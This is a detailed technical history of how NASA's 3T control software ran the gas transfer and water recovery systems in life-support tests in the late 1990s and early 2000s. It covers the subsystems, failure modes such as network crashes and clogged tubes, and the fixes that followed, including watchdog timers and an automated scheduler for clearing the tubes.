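The change of setpoints in step 3 is the best-documented example of the planner affecting the equipment in this test. Schreckenghost and colleagues mention the change but do not give the old or new values or explain the reason, which may have to do with the size of the airlock.

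In 1995 the airlock had a volume of 19.2 cubic meters. If the incinerator burned 100 grams of carbon, it would use about 270 grams of oxygen, or 0.2 cubic meters at ordinary pressure, and produce the same volume of carbon dioxide. If no other gas entered or left, the oxygen in the airlock would fall by about one percentage point, and the carbon dioxide would rise by the same amount, to more than 25 times its level in outdoor air. A controller set to hold the usual values would respond to this as a disturbance and might even remove the carbon dioxide meant for the wheat. Changing the setpoints for the duration of the burn would keep the lower tiers from correcting a mixture that was intended.

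Timing also matters because, if the incinerator started before the airlock had reached its new oxygen level, the software would have to raise the level while the burn was using oxygen quickly. Situations like this may have led Kortenkamp and colleagues to ask for finer timing.

3T scheduled the incinerator's burns and managed the gases around them, but it probably did not control the combustion. In a later paper, Kortenkamp and colleagues write that the control software "managed an incinerator". However, Schreckenghost and colleagues, in a more detailed account, describe separate incineration software that was shut down between burns and that people had to start.

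The 1998 paper on product gas transfer states that 3T "easily integrated with heterogeneous data systems". 3T did work with several existing systems, but one of them had to be reconnected manually at every burn (step 2).

### Dates of operation

The controls team began developing the PGT system in 1997 and ran it from October 6 through December 19 of that year, which is 75 days counting both dates. Dorais and colleagues count 73 days, and Kortenkamp and colleagues, in a later paper, also report 73 straight days "with minimal human intervention". The two-day difference may come from partial days at either end or from a short interruption that one account leaves out.

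At least one event during the test could have interrupted the software's run. Packham recalls a power failure across all of Johnson Space Center, when the backup generators did not start automatically and all of the life-support systems briefly lost power. People inside and outside the chamber put the equipment into a safe state before the power returned, and a quick survey found no damage. Packham does not date the failure, so it may have happened before October 6. If it happened later and also affected the control computers, the software did not run strictly continuously, whichever count is right.

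If the software ran until the last day of the test, it started about 16 days after the crew went inside. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not explain how the gases moved between the chambers during those days. Someone or something else must have controlled the transfer, which suggests that the test could proceed without 3T, though perhaps with more work for the engineers.

### The limits of the software's authority

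The software could send commands to the gas transfer equipment without a person approving each one, but it had no authority over the rest of the life-support system. The table compares the tasks the controls team lists with the equipment that Barta and the other NASA accounts describe.

| Function | Equipment | What the 3T software did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas exchange with the wheat | Oxygen concentrator, storage tanks and carbon dioxide supplies | Controlled the transfer |
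| Waste burning | Incinerator with its own software | Scheduled burns, saved oxygen for them and could send the exhaust to the wheat |
| Growing wheat | Lamps, hydroponic beds and nutrient supply | Scheduled planting and harvest, and controlled oxygen and carbon dioxide |
| Other air renewal for the crew | Units that removed carbon dioxide and generated oxygen | No listed task |
| Water recovery | Microbial bioreactors and further treatment stages | No listed task |

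People did the physical work of growing the wheat and managed its nutrient supply. They also carried the harvest to the crew chamber, where the crew baked fresh bread every five days. A plan that called for a harvest on a particular day therefore depended on people being available to carry it out.

*Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 1998) calls this form of supervisory monitoring "management by exception". When the software detected an abnormal condition that needed a person, it sounded an alarm in the control room. The engineers could therefore spend much less time at the PGT console than in earlier tests.

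Schreckenghost et al. describe the crew as intervening in exceptional or novel situations, which was the plan for a distant habitat. In the 1997 test, engineers in the control room had that role instead, so the test provides little evidence about whether four people inside a habitat, with other work to do, could have supervised the software.

The crew did have a large part in running other equipment. Two of the four were life-support specialists, who worked with the control room staff to maintain, repair and improve the systems in the chamber. Packham reports that failures occurred day and night, and that the specialists and sometimes the other crew members had to get up to deal with them. *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III 90-day Test* (1998) also makes maintenance and repair one of the main subjects of its account from inside the chamber.

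The crew could also operate some equipment by computer. On the last day, a false alarm cut off the water while Packham was in the shower, and he had to reset the tanks and valves using a mouse with soapy hands. Because the background noise was so constant, the crew often heard a pump or motor going wrong long before the control systems registered any effect. Packham does not name 3T in these accounts, and the equipment he describes was mostly outside its control. His accounts are evidence of how much human attention the whole test needed, not of faults in the gas transfer software.

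The phrase "minimal human intervention" has a limited meaning here, because staff remained in the control room for the other systems. Engineers did not have to watch the PGT console constantly, but if a problem had arisen with the crew's air, people on duty would still have learned of it and could have talked directly to the specialists inside.

The test's design also limited the harm a software error could do. Other equipment renewed most of the air and bottled oxygen was available, so a failure to transfer gas would probably have harmed the wheat before it endangered the crew. An incorrect transfer could have been more serious, because the software could send too much oxygen into an occupied chamber.

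This fairly narrow role suited the purpose of the test. According to the introduction to *Isolation*, a NASA collection edited by Lane, Sauer and Feeback, the project's primary goal was to test an integrated system for recycling water, processing waste and renewing air. The controls team had to demonstrate its software without putting that goal at risk. Managing gas transfer let the team do so on a task that involved a crew, living plants and a shared supply of oxygen, while people and existing software still controlled most of the equipment.

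## How did the software run the water recovery system?

In 1997 the 3T software controlled gas transfer and little else. In the integrated water recovery system (iWRS) it controlled all the equipment from the waste water tank to the drinkable water tank, with more than 200 sensors and actuators. Most of the control tasks were fairly simple. Making the four subsystems work together was harder, and the controls team did this mostly by having each subsystem react to the water that reached it.

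### From waste water to drinking water

The software was a means to the test's overall aim, which was to produce water of potable quality for at least six months. Both *Early Results of an Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Pickering, Wines and colleagues, 2001) and *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003) give this aim.

Waste water first enters the biological water processor (BWP), where bacteria remove organic compounds and ammonia, and then the reverse osmosis (RO) unit, which removes inorganic material. The clean water from the RO's membranes, called permeate, goes to the post-processing system (PPS). The remaining brine goes to the air evaporation system (AES), and the water recovered there also goes to the PPS. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) reports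 that about 85 percent of the clean water comes through the membranes and 15 percent from the brine.

Bonasso and colleagues published target values for the water at each stage:

| Measure | Waste water | After BWP | After RO and AES | After PPS | Typical tap water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ammonium (mg/L) | 800 | 300 | 75 | under 0.5 | not given |
| Organic carbon (mg/L) | 600 | 20 | 3 | under 0.5 | 1.5 |
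| Conductivity (mS) | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | under 0.01 | 0.15 |
| pH | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | not given |
| Bicarbonate (mg/L) | 0 | 500 | 50 | 3 | not given |

The second row's label is "total carbons", but it must mean organic carbon, because 500 milligrams of bicarbonate alone contain nearly 100 milligrams of carbon. Conductivity is an indirect measure of dissolved salts.

Under the targets, the bacteria should remove 97 percent of the organic carbon but only five-eighths of the ammonium, and should not change the conductivity. The RO and AES should then cut the conductivity by 97 percent, and the PPS should remove the small amounts that remain, to a standard well above that of tap water. Bonasso and colleagues give no measurements to compare with these targets.

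### Keeping the biological processor level

The BWP is a loop with two colonies of bacteria. Water first passes through the packed bed, a tank of ceramic pieces covered in bacteria that consume organic carbon. These bacteria get their oxygen from nitrates and nitrites in the water. The water then flows through the nitrifier, eight 300-foot coils of thin tubing, where other bacteria use oxygen from pumped air to turn ammonium into nitrates and nitrites.

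The packed bed therefore depends on chemicals that the next stage makes, so most of the water has to return to the bed. *Using CONFIG for Simulation of Operation of Water Recovery Subsystems*, by Malin, Flores and colleagues, reports that about 95 percent of the water returns and 5 percent goes to the reverse osmosis (RO) subsystem. At that rate, water would make 20 passes on average before leaving.

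After the nitrifier, a gas-liquid separator vents the nitrogen and carbon dioxide that the bacteria produce. The RO draws its water from this separator. The main control task for the BWP was to keep the separator about half full. Since the recirculating water enters and leaves at the same rate, the volume *V* in the separator depends on the other two flows:

d*V*/d*t* = *q*feed − *q*RO

The RO's main pump drew at a constant rate, so the software controlled the level by slowing the feed pump when the level rose and speeding it up when the level fell. When the BWP ran without the RO, the software could instead adjust the pump that removed treated water.

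Malin and colleagues describe water-level control as the main control activity of the sequencer, 3T's middle tier. On a robot, a loop that has to run continuously would normally be a skill, but the water level probably changed slowly enough for the sequencer to manage it. The drawback was that level control stopped whenever the sequencer did.

If the level went too high or too low, the software shut the BWP down. It also monitored the pressure in the recycle loop and in the nitrifier tubes. If the pressure in one tube was high, the software stopped only that tube's water and air pumps and issued a warning. The usual cause was bacterial growth narrowing the tube, and the controls team later added a scheduler that cleared the tubes automatically.

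### The reverse osmosis cycle

Bonasso and colleagues call the RO the "lynchpin" of the system because it draws from the BWP and supplies both of the other subsystems. It works in batches, and each four-and-a-half-hour cycle could have up to four phases:

1. In the primary phase, the RO draws water into a coiled pipe, which acts as a reservoir, and circulates it through an outer loop. Permeate passes through the membranes and leaves for the PPS.
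2. In the secondary phase, the remaining water circulates through a shorter inner loop. A recirculation pump pushes it harder against the membranes, which keeps up the output as the brine becomes more concentrated.
3. In the purge phase, the brine goes to the AES, and the RO can begin a new batch.
4. In the slough phase, the recirculation pump runs backwards at a third of its normal speed to clean particles off the membranes. This takes no more than four minutes and is not part of every cycle. At the start of the test, the software did it after every eight cycles, or 36 hours.

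Accounts of the BWP also use the word "slough", but for an unrelated operation in which a strong flow of air strips bacterial growth from the nitrifier tubes.

Biswas and colleagues count six modes of operation. In their description, the RO leaves the primary phase when the brine's concentration passes a preset level, and starts a purge when the output has fallen significantly. But Bonasso and colleagues mention a phase timer, which the software restored after a stoppage so that the RO could resume partway through a phase. The running system may therefore have changed phases based at least partly on elapsed time.

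The reverse osmosis system had automatic shutdowns for back pressure on the membranes, permeate conductivity, and loss of pressure in the recirculation loops. A separate monitor kept the recirculation pump from starting before the feed pump.

### Evaporating the brine

Each purge filled a reservoir in the AES, where a wick soaked up the brine. Hot air blowing across the wick carried off water vapor and left the solids behind. A heat exchanger then cooled the air so that the water condensed into a tank.

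The software started the AES when the brine in the reservoir reached the second level switch, and put it on standby when the lowest switch read dry. With only one switch, a controller might have started and stopped the equipment repeatedly as the level moved around that point. The heaters were poorly suited to this because they were slow to warm the air and could take more than ten minutes to cool down.

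The AES pumped its condensate to the PPS when the tank reached a certain level. It also did so whenever the RO was not sending permeate, for instance during a purge, to keep the flow through the PPS as steady as possible.

The software shut down the AES if it overheated or if the heat exchanger lost coolant. The software could not deal with a spent wick. A wick typically lasted 45 days, after which the conductivity of the condensate showed that it needed replacing. Engineers then started a procedure to dry the wick and replaced it by hand.

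### Polishing the water

The PPS removes trace inorganic material with beds of ion exchange resin and trace organic material with ultraviolet lamps. An oxygen concentrator adds oxygen to the water, according to Schreckenghost and colleagues.

The PPS software monitored the pressure of the incoming water. When the pressure rose above a threshold, which meant water was arriving from the RO or the AES, the software started the oxygen concentrator and switched on some of the lamps. The number of lamps depended on the measured total organic carbon (TOC), so cleaner water needed less power. When the pressure fell, the software turned everything off.

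It also had to decide whether the treated water was good enough to keep. An analyzer measured the TOC of the water at that moment, and a scale weighed the product tank to show how much water had gone in. From these the software calculated an average weighted by volume, which amounts to:

*C* = Σ *c*ᵢ·*V*ᵢ / Σ *V*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is the TOC of each addition to the tank and *V*ᵢ is its volume. Suppose the tank holds 50 liters at 0.3 milligrams per liter and receives 2 liters at 2 milligrams per liter. The new water has four times the target TOC of 0.5, but the average in the tank rises only to about 0.37. The average matters because a crew would drink the mixture, although poor water would eventually spoil the whole tank if it kept arriving. When the TOC was too high, the software sent the water back to the feed tank at the start of the chain.

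The PPS also had shutdowns for overheated lamps and for high conductivity in the treated water, which indicated that the resin was used up.

### Four loosely coupled agents

Bonasso and colleagues treated the subsystems, each together with its control software, as "four loosely coupled agents". Each agent reacted mainly to the amount and quality of the water it received, and only rarely to what another subsystem was doing.

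They list four exceptions:

- The AES sent condensate to the PPS when the RO was not supplying it.
- The RO checked the level in the BWP's separator to make sure there was enough water to draw.
- The PPS software compared its inlet pressure with the pumps and valves of the RO and AES. If the pressure was low but the pumps and valves indicated that water was flowing, the PPS started anyway.
- When the ion exchange beds were completely exhausted, the RO and AES software detected the high conductivity in the PPS and returned their water to the feed tank.

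The rule for conflicting readings in the PPS seems sensible. Running the lamps unnecessarily when the pressure sensor was right would waste some power, but relying on the sensor when it was wrong could have let untreated organic material reach the product tank.

The water system needed the overall supervisory controller that Jones mentions less, because its subsystems were not tightly coupled. Water moved mostly in one direction, and the separator, the brine reservoir and the condensate tank could each absorb a short mismatch between subsystems. The subsystems also did not compete for a scarce supply, unlike the crew and the incinerator, which competed for oxygen in 1997.

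The same approach helped when staff took a subsystem out of service. They could use the user interface to tell the software for the other subsystems which neighboring subsystems were available. If staff shut down the AES to replace its wick, brine from the RO went to an overflow tank, and the software pumped it back when the AES was running again. If the PPS was down, the RO and AES sent their water to the feed tank or to a drain, depending on the test's requirements.

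But the connections meant that procedures such as the one for the condensate tank needed extra methods to cover more situations. The design reduced the need for central coordination partly by putting more of that work into the procedures.

### What happened when the RO shut down

Bonasso and colleagues illustrate the design with a failure of the RO, the subsystem on which the others depended most. Suppose high pressure triggers its automatic shutdown. It stops drawing water from the BWP, stops sending permeate to the PPS, and produces no more brine for the AES. The rest of the system then reacts as follows:

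1. The AES detects that the RO is no longer supplying the PPS, so it pumps condensate there instead.
2. The condensate tank eventually runs empty. The PPS no longer receives any water, and its software puts it on standby.
3. The AES, with no new brine to process, also goes on standby.
4. In the BWP, the water level in the separator rises because the RO has stopped drawing from it. The software slows the feed pump to compensate, until the pump reaches zero and the BWP is effectively on standby too.

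No central procedure has to shut down the three working subsystems. The AES takes over supplying the PPS, as it does during every normal purge, and the BWP uses its usual level control. The feed pump would slow in the same way whether the RO had failed, an engineer had switched it off, or a pipe between them was blocked, so the programmers did not have to anticipate each cause separately.

Recovery should be similarly simple. When the RO starts drawing water again, the level in the separator falls and the feed pump speeds up. The PPS and AES restart when water and brine reach them.

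The system could stay safely in standby for only a limited time, because the bacteria still needed feed water every few hours. Somebody would have needed to repair the RO fairly soon or switch the BWP to stand-alone operation. Bonasso and colleagues do not explain how long the BWP could remain in standby or whether its recycle pump kept running.

The example is also an easy case because a stopped RO obviously affects its neighbors. Water that flows at the normal rate but has the wrong composition is harder to handle, because pressure and level readings may look normal. The system relied on its conductivity and TOC measurements in such cases, and on the special rule for exhausted resin beds.

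### The planner had little to do

Bonasso and colleagues write that the loosely coupled design "obviated the need for automated generative planning", in which software works out a new sequence of tasks from a goal. Malin and colleagues, who worked in the same division at Johnson but outside the controls team, report that the general planner had not been used to control the water system.

Test engineers made most of the top-level control decisions. They chose the flow rates and the route for rejected water, decided when to replace a wick, and experimented with how often to clean the membranes. The top tier of 3T was meant for decisions like these, which involve looking ahead and weighing one goal against another.

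The water test is therefore weak evidence about automated planning. Bonasso and colleagues describe it as a chance to prove the entire architecture useful, and they point to the scheduler for the nitrifier tubes as the top tier's contribution. But they also call the scheduling problem simple, and it arose about midway through the test. The reported 98.75 percent of hours without an attendant reflects the work of the skills, the sequencer and the people who made the plans.

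Bonasso and colleagues expect that a complete habitat would still need a planner, because the water system would be only one of several similarly complex systems and would have to meet demands from crops, air and waste treatment. The 1997 test is better evidence for that view than the water test.

### What the test points varied

The team divided the test into "test points", each with a different configuration of loads and flows. The values in the last column below are calculated by assuming that each person produced the same amount of waste water a day.

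| Test point | Waste load | Hours of operation a day | AES condensate returned to the feed tank? | Waste water to process per hour, compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 people | 24 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 2 people | 24 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 4 people | 24 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 2 people | 18 | No | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 people | 18 | Yes | 1.33 |

The 18-hour configurations left six hours a day for maintenance. Returning the condensate to the feed tank reduced the load on the ion exchange beds, but it meant the system treated some water twice. At the higher rates, the software also returned some of the RO permeate to the feed tank during the part of the cycle when the permeate's conductivity was highest.

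A test point ended when the system could no longer meet the potable standard, which in practice meant that the TOC of the water leaving the last of three resin beds had passed a preset limit. The team had expected this to take 30 to 40 days, but with the original beds it might have taken three months. With the smaller beds, the five test points averaged about two months each.

The length of a test point thus depended on the resin and the water reaching it. It shows little about the software, except that the software kept the equipment running long enough for the resin to be what limited the test. None of the five configurations included a deliberate fault, so the controls team learned how 3T handled failures only from those that happened to occur.

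The changes between test points made work for the programmers. For example, they had to modify the procedure for pumping condensate when a test point called for sending it back to the feed tank. Kortenkamp and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that even small changes to the equipment or the overall goals required significant and expensive recoding. Programmers still had to write each new procedure, although 3T made it easy to install one while the system was running.

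### Building the software before the hardware

The controls team wrote its first procedures using simulated equipment. This work mainly produced a specification for each subsystem's skills, listing all the commands and readings the procedures would need.

The team members who wrote the real skills tested them on a rack of processors in their own laboratory, using another set of simple hardware simulations. When a subsystem was ready, they installed its skills in the water laboratory, checked each data channel, and used a graphical interface to switch individual skills on and off. The team could deliver this low-level control within two weeks of the hardware's installation. The team then installed the sequencer's procedures and, once all four subsystems worked separately, added the procedures that connected them.

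The initial software took about four and a half months in total. This is probably working time rather than calendar time, since the second pair of subsystems began running eight months after the first. The team had already controlled a biological processor of the same kind in 1999, which gave it a head start. Bonasso and colleagues do not report how many people did the work, so the cost cannot be calculated from this figure.

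Malin and colleagues later built a more detailed simulation of the BWP with a tool called CONFIG, which can represent both gradual changes, such as a rising water level, and sudden ones, such as a valve closing. They designed it to find mistakes whose effects appear far from their cause. For example, a procedure might correctly open a valve to fill a tank but ignore a second valve, farther along the pipe, that an earlier procedure had closed. A programmer who checked only the first valve could miss the problem until the tank was nearly empty.

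Researchers connected the simulation to the 3T software that was controlling the real BWP, after removing only some user interface code. In the simulation, the BWP ran by itself. The software correctly adjusted the treated-water pump to hold the level in the separator, and shut the system down when the level became too high or too low.

This gives some confirmation of the level control from people who had not written it, but the simulated bacteria were much simpler than real ones. They removed carbon and ammonium according to linear formulas, and the model left out the weeks that new colonies take to establish themselves. Malin and colleagues had not yet tested the procedures for clogged tubes. They also note that some failures in the water laboratory came from the bacteria's sensitivity to their surroundings, which the simulation could not reproduce.

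## What went wrong over months of running, and how was the software changed?

The most damaging failures in the water test began in the computer network, while the water equipment was working normally. Bonasso and colleagues report that faulty data stopped the sequencer about every six weeks, that the laboratory lost power five or six times, and that hardware failures forced about 25 halts. That is roughly forty interruptions in a little over a year, or about three a month. Schreckenghost and colleagues call such problems infrequent, which is fair for experimental equipment. But a fault at night could do harm for hours before anyone noticed, because the system ran unattended, and other faults took months to appear.

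### A network failure at night

The programs in the control system exchanged messages through a central server. The skill managers sent readings through it, the sequencer read them and sent back instructions, and the display and logging programs connected to it as well. A network failure went through these steps:

1. A faulty packet of data reached the sequencer, which could not handle the values and stopped.
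2. The sequencer no longer read its messages, so they piled up in the server.
3. After about an hour, the server crashed.
4. The crash brought down every program connected to the server, including the skill managers.
5. The circuit boards that passed commands to the equipment kept their last settings. Pumps continued at the same speed and valves stayed in position, with no software running to change them.

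According to Bonasso and colleagues, this always happened between the last evening check, at about 11 pm, and the arrival of the laboratory staff about six hours later. They do not explain why. During the day, people in the laboratory may have noticed a stopped sequencer and restarted it within the hour, so that only the failures at night reached the last step.

When the sequencer stopped, the procedures for the BWP's water level and the AES condensate tank stopped with it. The skill managers kept running for the next hour but received no commands to change a pump or a valve, so the equipment was effectively without control well before the server crashed.

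Twice, the last settings were harmful. In one case, the AES condensate pump was on, so it emptied its tank and then pushed air into the ion exchange beds of the PPS. The team had to shut the equipment down and repack the beds by hand.

In the other case, the software had slowed the feed pump to correct the water level in the BWP's separator. Normally it would have sped the pump up again once the level fell, but the pump stayed slow while the RO kept drawing water at its usual rate. The separator emptied, and the RO pulled air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them.

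The RO's check on the separator's level did not save the membranes, probably because it was also one of the sequencer's procedures.

In both accidents, a pump in one subsystem damaged the next subsystem in line. A simulation like the one by Malin and colleagues could have revealed these accidents only if it had also included the failure of the sequencer and the message server.

### Watchdog timers

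The team responded by adding a watchdog timer to each skill manager to measure the time since the sequencer last communicated. If this exceeded five minutes, the skill manager put its subsystem into a protected state. The AES skill manager, for example, turned off the heaters and the condensate pump. The BWP skill manager switched the BWP to stand-alone operation and stopped the pumps that moved water in and out.

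The timers also improved the warnings. At first, the engineers' displays could detect little more than the loss of their own connection to a skill manager. In a network failure, that loss would have come about an hour after the sequencer stopped. With the timers, the BWP skill manager broadcast the loss of contact with the sequencer, and a display could show how long it had lasted.

The skill managers had to act before the server crashed and stopped them too, so five minutes left a wide margin. In the invented example above, the separator would have lost only 100 milliliters in that time. A shorter limit would have reduced the loss further, but harmless network delays might have triggered it. Even with the timers, a condensate pump with an almost empty tank could still run dry for a few minutes.

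The team added the timers soon after restarting the first test point in March 2001, and Bonasso and colleagues report that the timers protected the system from network failures for the rest of the test. Unattended operation had begun in February, so the equipment had run for some weeks without this protection. The accident with the ion exchange beds probably happened around this time, because the AES and PPS had come online only in December.

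The timers dealt with the consequences of a stopped sequencer but did not prevent it from stopping. At one failure every six weeks, it would stop eight or nine times a year, and if that rate held steady, most of the failures would have come after the timers were added. Each of these would have left the subsystems in their protected states until somebody restarted the software. Checking the data and discarding faulty packets might have avoided many of these stoppages, but the developers do not mention a program that did this.

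### Power failures

When the power failed, the valves again stayed in their last positions, but all the pumps stopped. No pump could run a tank dry, but water no longer circulated around the bacteria in the BWP. The same thing had happened in 2000, when a failing power supply reset the computers that controlled the BWP.

If the power failed just after the 11 pm check, nobody would reach the laboratory for five or six hours, until 4 or 5 am. The bacteria could go about that long without feed water. Once the staff learned to revive the colonies after such a gap, power failures caused little trouble.

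Neither "leave everything as it is" nor "stop everything" was therefore a safe default for the whole system:

| Subsystem | Risk if settings stay the same | Risk if everything stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BWP | The separator can run dry | The bacteria can die within hours |
| RO | Air from an empty separator can ruin the membranes | No reported damage |
| AES | The condensate pump can empty its tank | No reported damage |
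| PPS | Air from the condensate pump can enter the resin beds | No reported damage |

The watchdog timers therefore needed a different protected state for each subsystem. Stand-alone operation isolated the BWP from neighboring subsystems, while its recycle pump presumably kept water moving past the bacteria. An ordinary shutdown of the BWP would have been safe for only a few hours if it also stopped this circulation.

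### Restarting from a log

Hardware failures and power losses required about thirty restarts. Before each one, somebody had to work out what every subsystem had been doing when it stopped. To avoid this, the team wrote a RAP that recorded the state of the whole system every 30 seconds. When the staff restarted the software, the sequencer read the last record and determined how to continue.

Bonasso and colleagues give the example of an RO that had stopped 20 minutes into its secondary phase. The sequencer would set the valves for that phase if they were not already in position, check that the necessary pumps were on, move the phase timer forward to 20 minutes, and resume monitoring. After a power failure, the valves would usually be in position and the pumps off, so the sequencer could skip the valve commands and start the pumps.

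A record up to 30 seconds old is accurate enough for a cycle that lasts four and a half hours. The log contained the state of the controls, but an engineer still had to judge whether the bacteria needed reviving. Somebody also had to go to the laboratory, because security concerns had kept the team from trying to send commands remotely. The developers report that the log made restarts faster and less prone to error, but they give no restart times.

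### Memory leaks

A program leaks memory when it keeps reserving small amounts without releasing them. The controls team found leaks in all the software it had installed in the water laboratory, including the skill managers, the sequencer, and the programs that exchanged messages with them.

Ordinary testing had not revealed the leaks because their effects took weeks to build up. The skill managers broadcast their readings every 15 seconds, or 5,760 times a day. If a program lost one kilobyte with each broadcast (an invented figure), it would lose about one megabyte in a four-hour test, which probably nobody would notice. After three weeks, the loss would be about 120 megabytes, a serious amount for a computer of that period.

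A leak of this size would hardly have mattered on a robot that ran for a few hours. Bonasso and colleagues recommend measuring memory use for several days before delivering such software. That should be enough because a steady upward trend shows up long before the memory runs out.

### Worn equipment and drifting readings

The team eventually replaced almost every computer in the control system, but disk and memory failures were easy to detect and repair. Faults in the water equipment were harder. Over twelve months, pressure sensors, flow meters, a dew point sensor, the AES blower and the RO's main feed pump all deteriorated. The feed pump's failure stopped the test, but most of the other symptoms were intermittent.

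At first, neither the controls engineers nor the water team had enough experience to tell software problems from hardware problems. They had few tools for recording intermittent faults, so they added code to trace each one and spent a long time studying the results. After about six months, they knew the subsystems well enough to find causes more easily. A crew with new equipment on a distant mission would probably go through a similar learning period, with fewer specialists to help.

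Sensors also drifted from their calibration. Each skill converted the raw number from an instrument, *n*, into a physical value, *x*, with a linear equation:

*x* = *a*·*n* + *b*

When an instrument drifted, the team had to measure new values for *a* and *b* and recompile the skill. Until then, the software would use the wrong value in every check that involved the sensor, so it might stop healthy equipment or fail to stop equipment in danger.

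### Devices that took longer to respond

Some devices became slower during the test. When the sequencer waited for a device such as the PPS oxygen concentrator and confirmation did not arrive in time, it was often because the device now took several seconds longer than it had at the start. The controls engineers called this "activation drift" and became good at recognizing it.

Suppose the time limit for the concentrator was 100 seconds (another invented figure). If the concentrator once took 90 seconds and now takes 103, it will exceed the limit even though it still works. An engineer can raise the limit to 120 seconds, but the software will then take 20 seconds longer to detect a real failure. That delay usually matters little for slow equipment. The bigger problem is that somebody has to notice the drift and keep adjusting the limits.

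Bonasso and colleagues expected that a complete habitat would have too many such changes for people to follow, and suggested using machine learning to help. During the test, they relied on engineers who knew the equipment.

### Cleaning the membranes more often

The RO's cleaning schedule also had to change as its membranes aged. With a cleaning every eight cycles, water quality began to fall toward the end of the last two cycles. The team experimented for more than a week and a half before settling on a cleaning every four cycles, or 18 hours. The right interval depended on the membrane's age and how much water the system was recycling, so the team sometimes had to find a new one each month.

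To choose the interval, the RO engineer needed to compare water quality with the number of cleanings. But the logs often missed cleanings, because each took no more than four minutes and the logging program saved readings only every five minutes. If cleanings started at random times, the logs would miss a four-minute cleaning one time in five and a two-minute cleaning three times in five.

To solve this without making the logs much larger, the controls team added a detector to the RO display program. The detector checked the 15-second data for the recirculation pump running backwards and wrote a yes or no in the next five-minute record. The engineer could then count cleanings without searching days of detailed sequencer logs.

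### The clogged nitrifier tubes

The nitrifier tubes in the BWP caused the most persistent problem of the test. *Membrane Bioreactor for the Treatment of Simulated Wastewater* (Morse, Jackson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2002) describes eight tubes with an inside diameter of one-eighth of an inch (about 3 millimeters). It gives each tube's length as 200 feet, while Bonasso and colleagues give 300. In a tube this narrow, a film of bacteria half a millimeter thick would block slightly more than half of the opening.

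If one tube clogged, more water flowed through the others, and the extra pressure could tear healthy film from their walls. Losing this film reduced the BWP's capacity to convert ammonium.

To prevent this, laboratory staff sloughed the tubes by hand. They raised the airflow through one tube to its maximum for several minutes, until enough film had come loose for the pressure to return to normal. The BWP therefore needed regular attendance during this period, even though the control software ran unattended. The tubes had to be sloughed more often as the film matured, and eventually staff had to come in at night and on weekends. They sometimes forgot a tube or were late, and it clogged. In time, the tubes needed more sloughs than staff could perform.

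About midway through the test, the BWP's engineer asked whether the top tier of 3T could help. The controls team wrote a scheduler that did the following once an hour:

1. It compared the pressure in each tube with the maximum that the staff had set for that tube.
2. It ranked the tubes by this difference and by the time since each tube's last slough.
3. It called a new RAP that raised the airflow for a specified period, as the staff had done by hand.

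The published description does not explain how the scheduler combined the two parts of the ranking. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that pressure came first, with time used only to break ties:

| Tube | Pressure (kPa) | Maximum (kPa) | Difference (kPa) | Hours since last slough | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 130 | 140 | −10 | 30 | 3 |
| B | 120 | 100 | +20 | 5 | 2 |
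| C | 100 | 80 | +20 | 14 | 1 |

Tube A has the highest pressure but ranks last because it is still below its maximum. B and C exceed their limits by the same amount, so C goes first because it has waited longer. A rule that added 2 kilopascals for each hour of waiting would score A at 50, B at 30 and C at 48, putting A first. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the scheduler mainly responds to tubes already over their maximum or also acts before others exceed theirs. The staff could influence the order under either rule by changing a tube's maximum pressure.

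The scheduler was a small program for one job, which is probably why Malin and colleagues could report that the planner was unused. The sequencer sent the schedule to the BWP display and the logs. When the scheduler was new and engineers wanted to watch it work, the software also emailed subscribers a notice of each slough.

Toward the end of the last test point, the software was sloughing one tube an hour, day and night, so each of the eight tubes would have been sloughed about three times a day. If the scheduler treated only one tube at each hourly check, it could not have sloughed them any more often.

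Eventually air alone could no longer lower the pressure in a few of the tubes, and staff resumed some of the manual work. They periodically cleaned a filter in the nitrifier and released pressure through hand-operated valves along the tubes. Bonasso and colleagues still believe that the water team could not have kept the BWP viable after the first half of the test without automatic sloughing. This is plausible given the earlier missed sloughs and the number needed later, although a larger night staff might have managed without automation.

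Morse and colleagues, who were outside the controls team, also reported problems with the tubes, including low rates of ammonia conversion and "high operational maintenance requirements". One of them also worked on Johnson's water tests. The group was already looking for a replacement that could work in zero gravity, where the reactor had to supply oxygen without forming bubbles.

*Development of a Nitrifying Bioreactor for the Treatment of Wastewater* (2004) compared one candidate, in which oxygen passes through hollow fiber membranes, with Texas Tech University's one-twentieth-scale replica of the Johnson system. The candidate converted 60.7 percent of the ammonium over 120 days, while the replica's biological system, including its tubes, converted 52.3 percent over 109 days. A better reactor would have reduced the need to clear the tubes, which the scheduler could do more reliably than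 people.

### Rewriting the condensate procedure

The procedure for the AES condensate tank originally sent water to the PPS whenever the RO was not doing so. Over the course of the test, the team added three rules:

- If the tank was full, pump the water to the PPS to prevent an overflow.
- If the water leaving the PPS had high conductivity, hold the condensate back.
- If the test point required condensate to go to the feed tank, change how the full-tank rule worked.

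Each rule is easy to understand, but the rules can conflict. When the tank is full and the conductivity is high, one rule requires pumping and another requires waiting. The procedure now depended on four conditions with two possible values each, giving 16 combinations: whether the RO was supplying water, whether the tank was full, whether the conductivity was high, and where the test point sent the condensate. The seven methods in the final procedure presumably covered several combinations each, but the programmers still had to make sure that no combination led to the wrong action.

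### Correcting the organic carbon calculation

The second change affected how the PPS determined whether to keep its water. While the PPS was returning water to the feed tank, none entered the product tank, so the skills did not update the average total organic carbon (TOC).

This caused little error early in the test, when high readings were rare and brief. As the AES wicks and RO membranes deteriorated, the high readings became more frequent and lasted longer, and the average became less accurate.

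To correct it, the software needed the amount of water that would have entered the tank. It could calculate this from the flow out of the RO and AES, but the PPS skills had no access to the RO's flow data because they ran on a different rack of computers. The sequencer had access to both the flows and the TOC readings, so the controls team wrote a new RAP that took over the calculation while the PPS was rejecting water. When the average fell below the allowed value, the sequencer sent the water to the product tank again and passed the updated figures back to the PPS skills.

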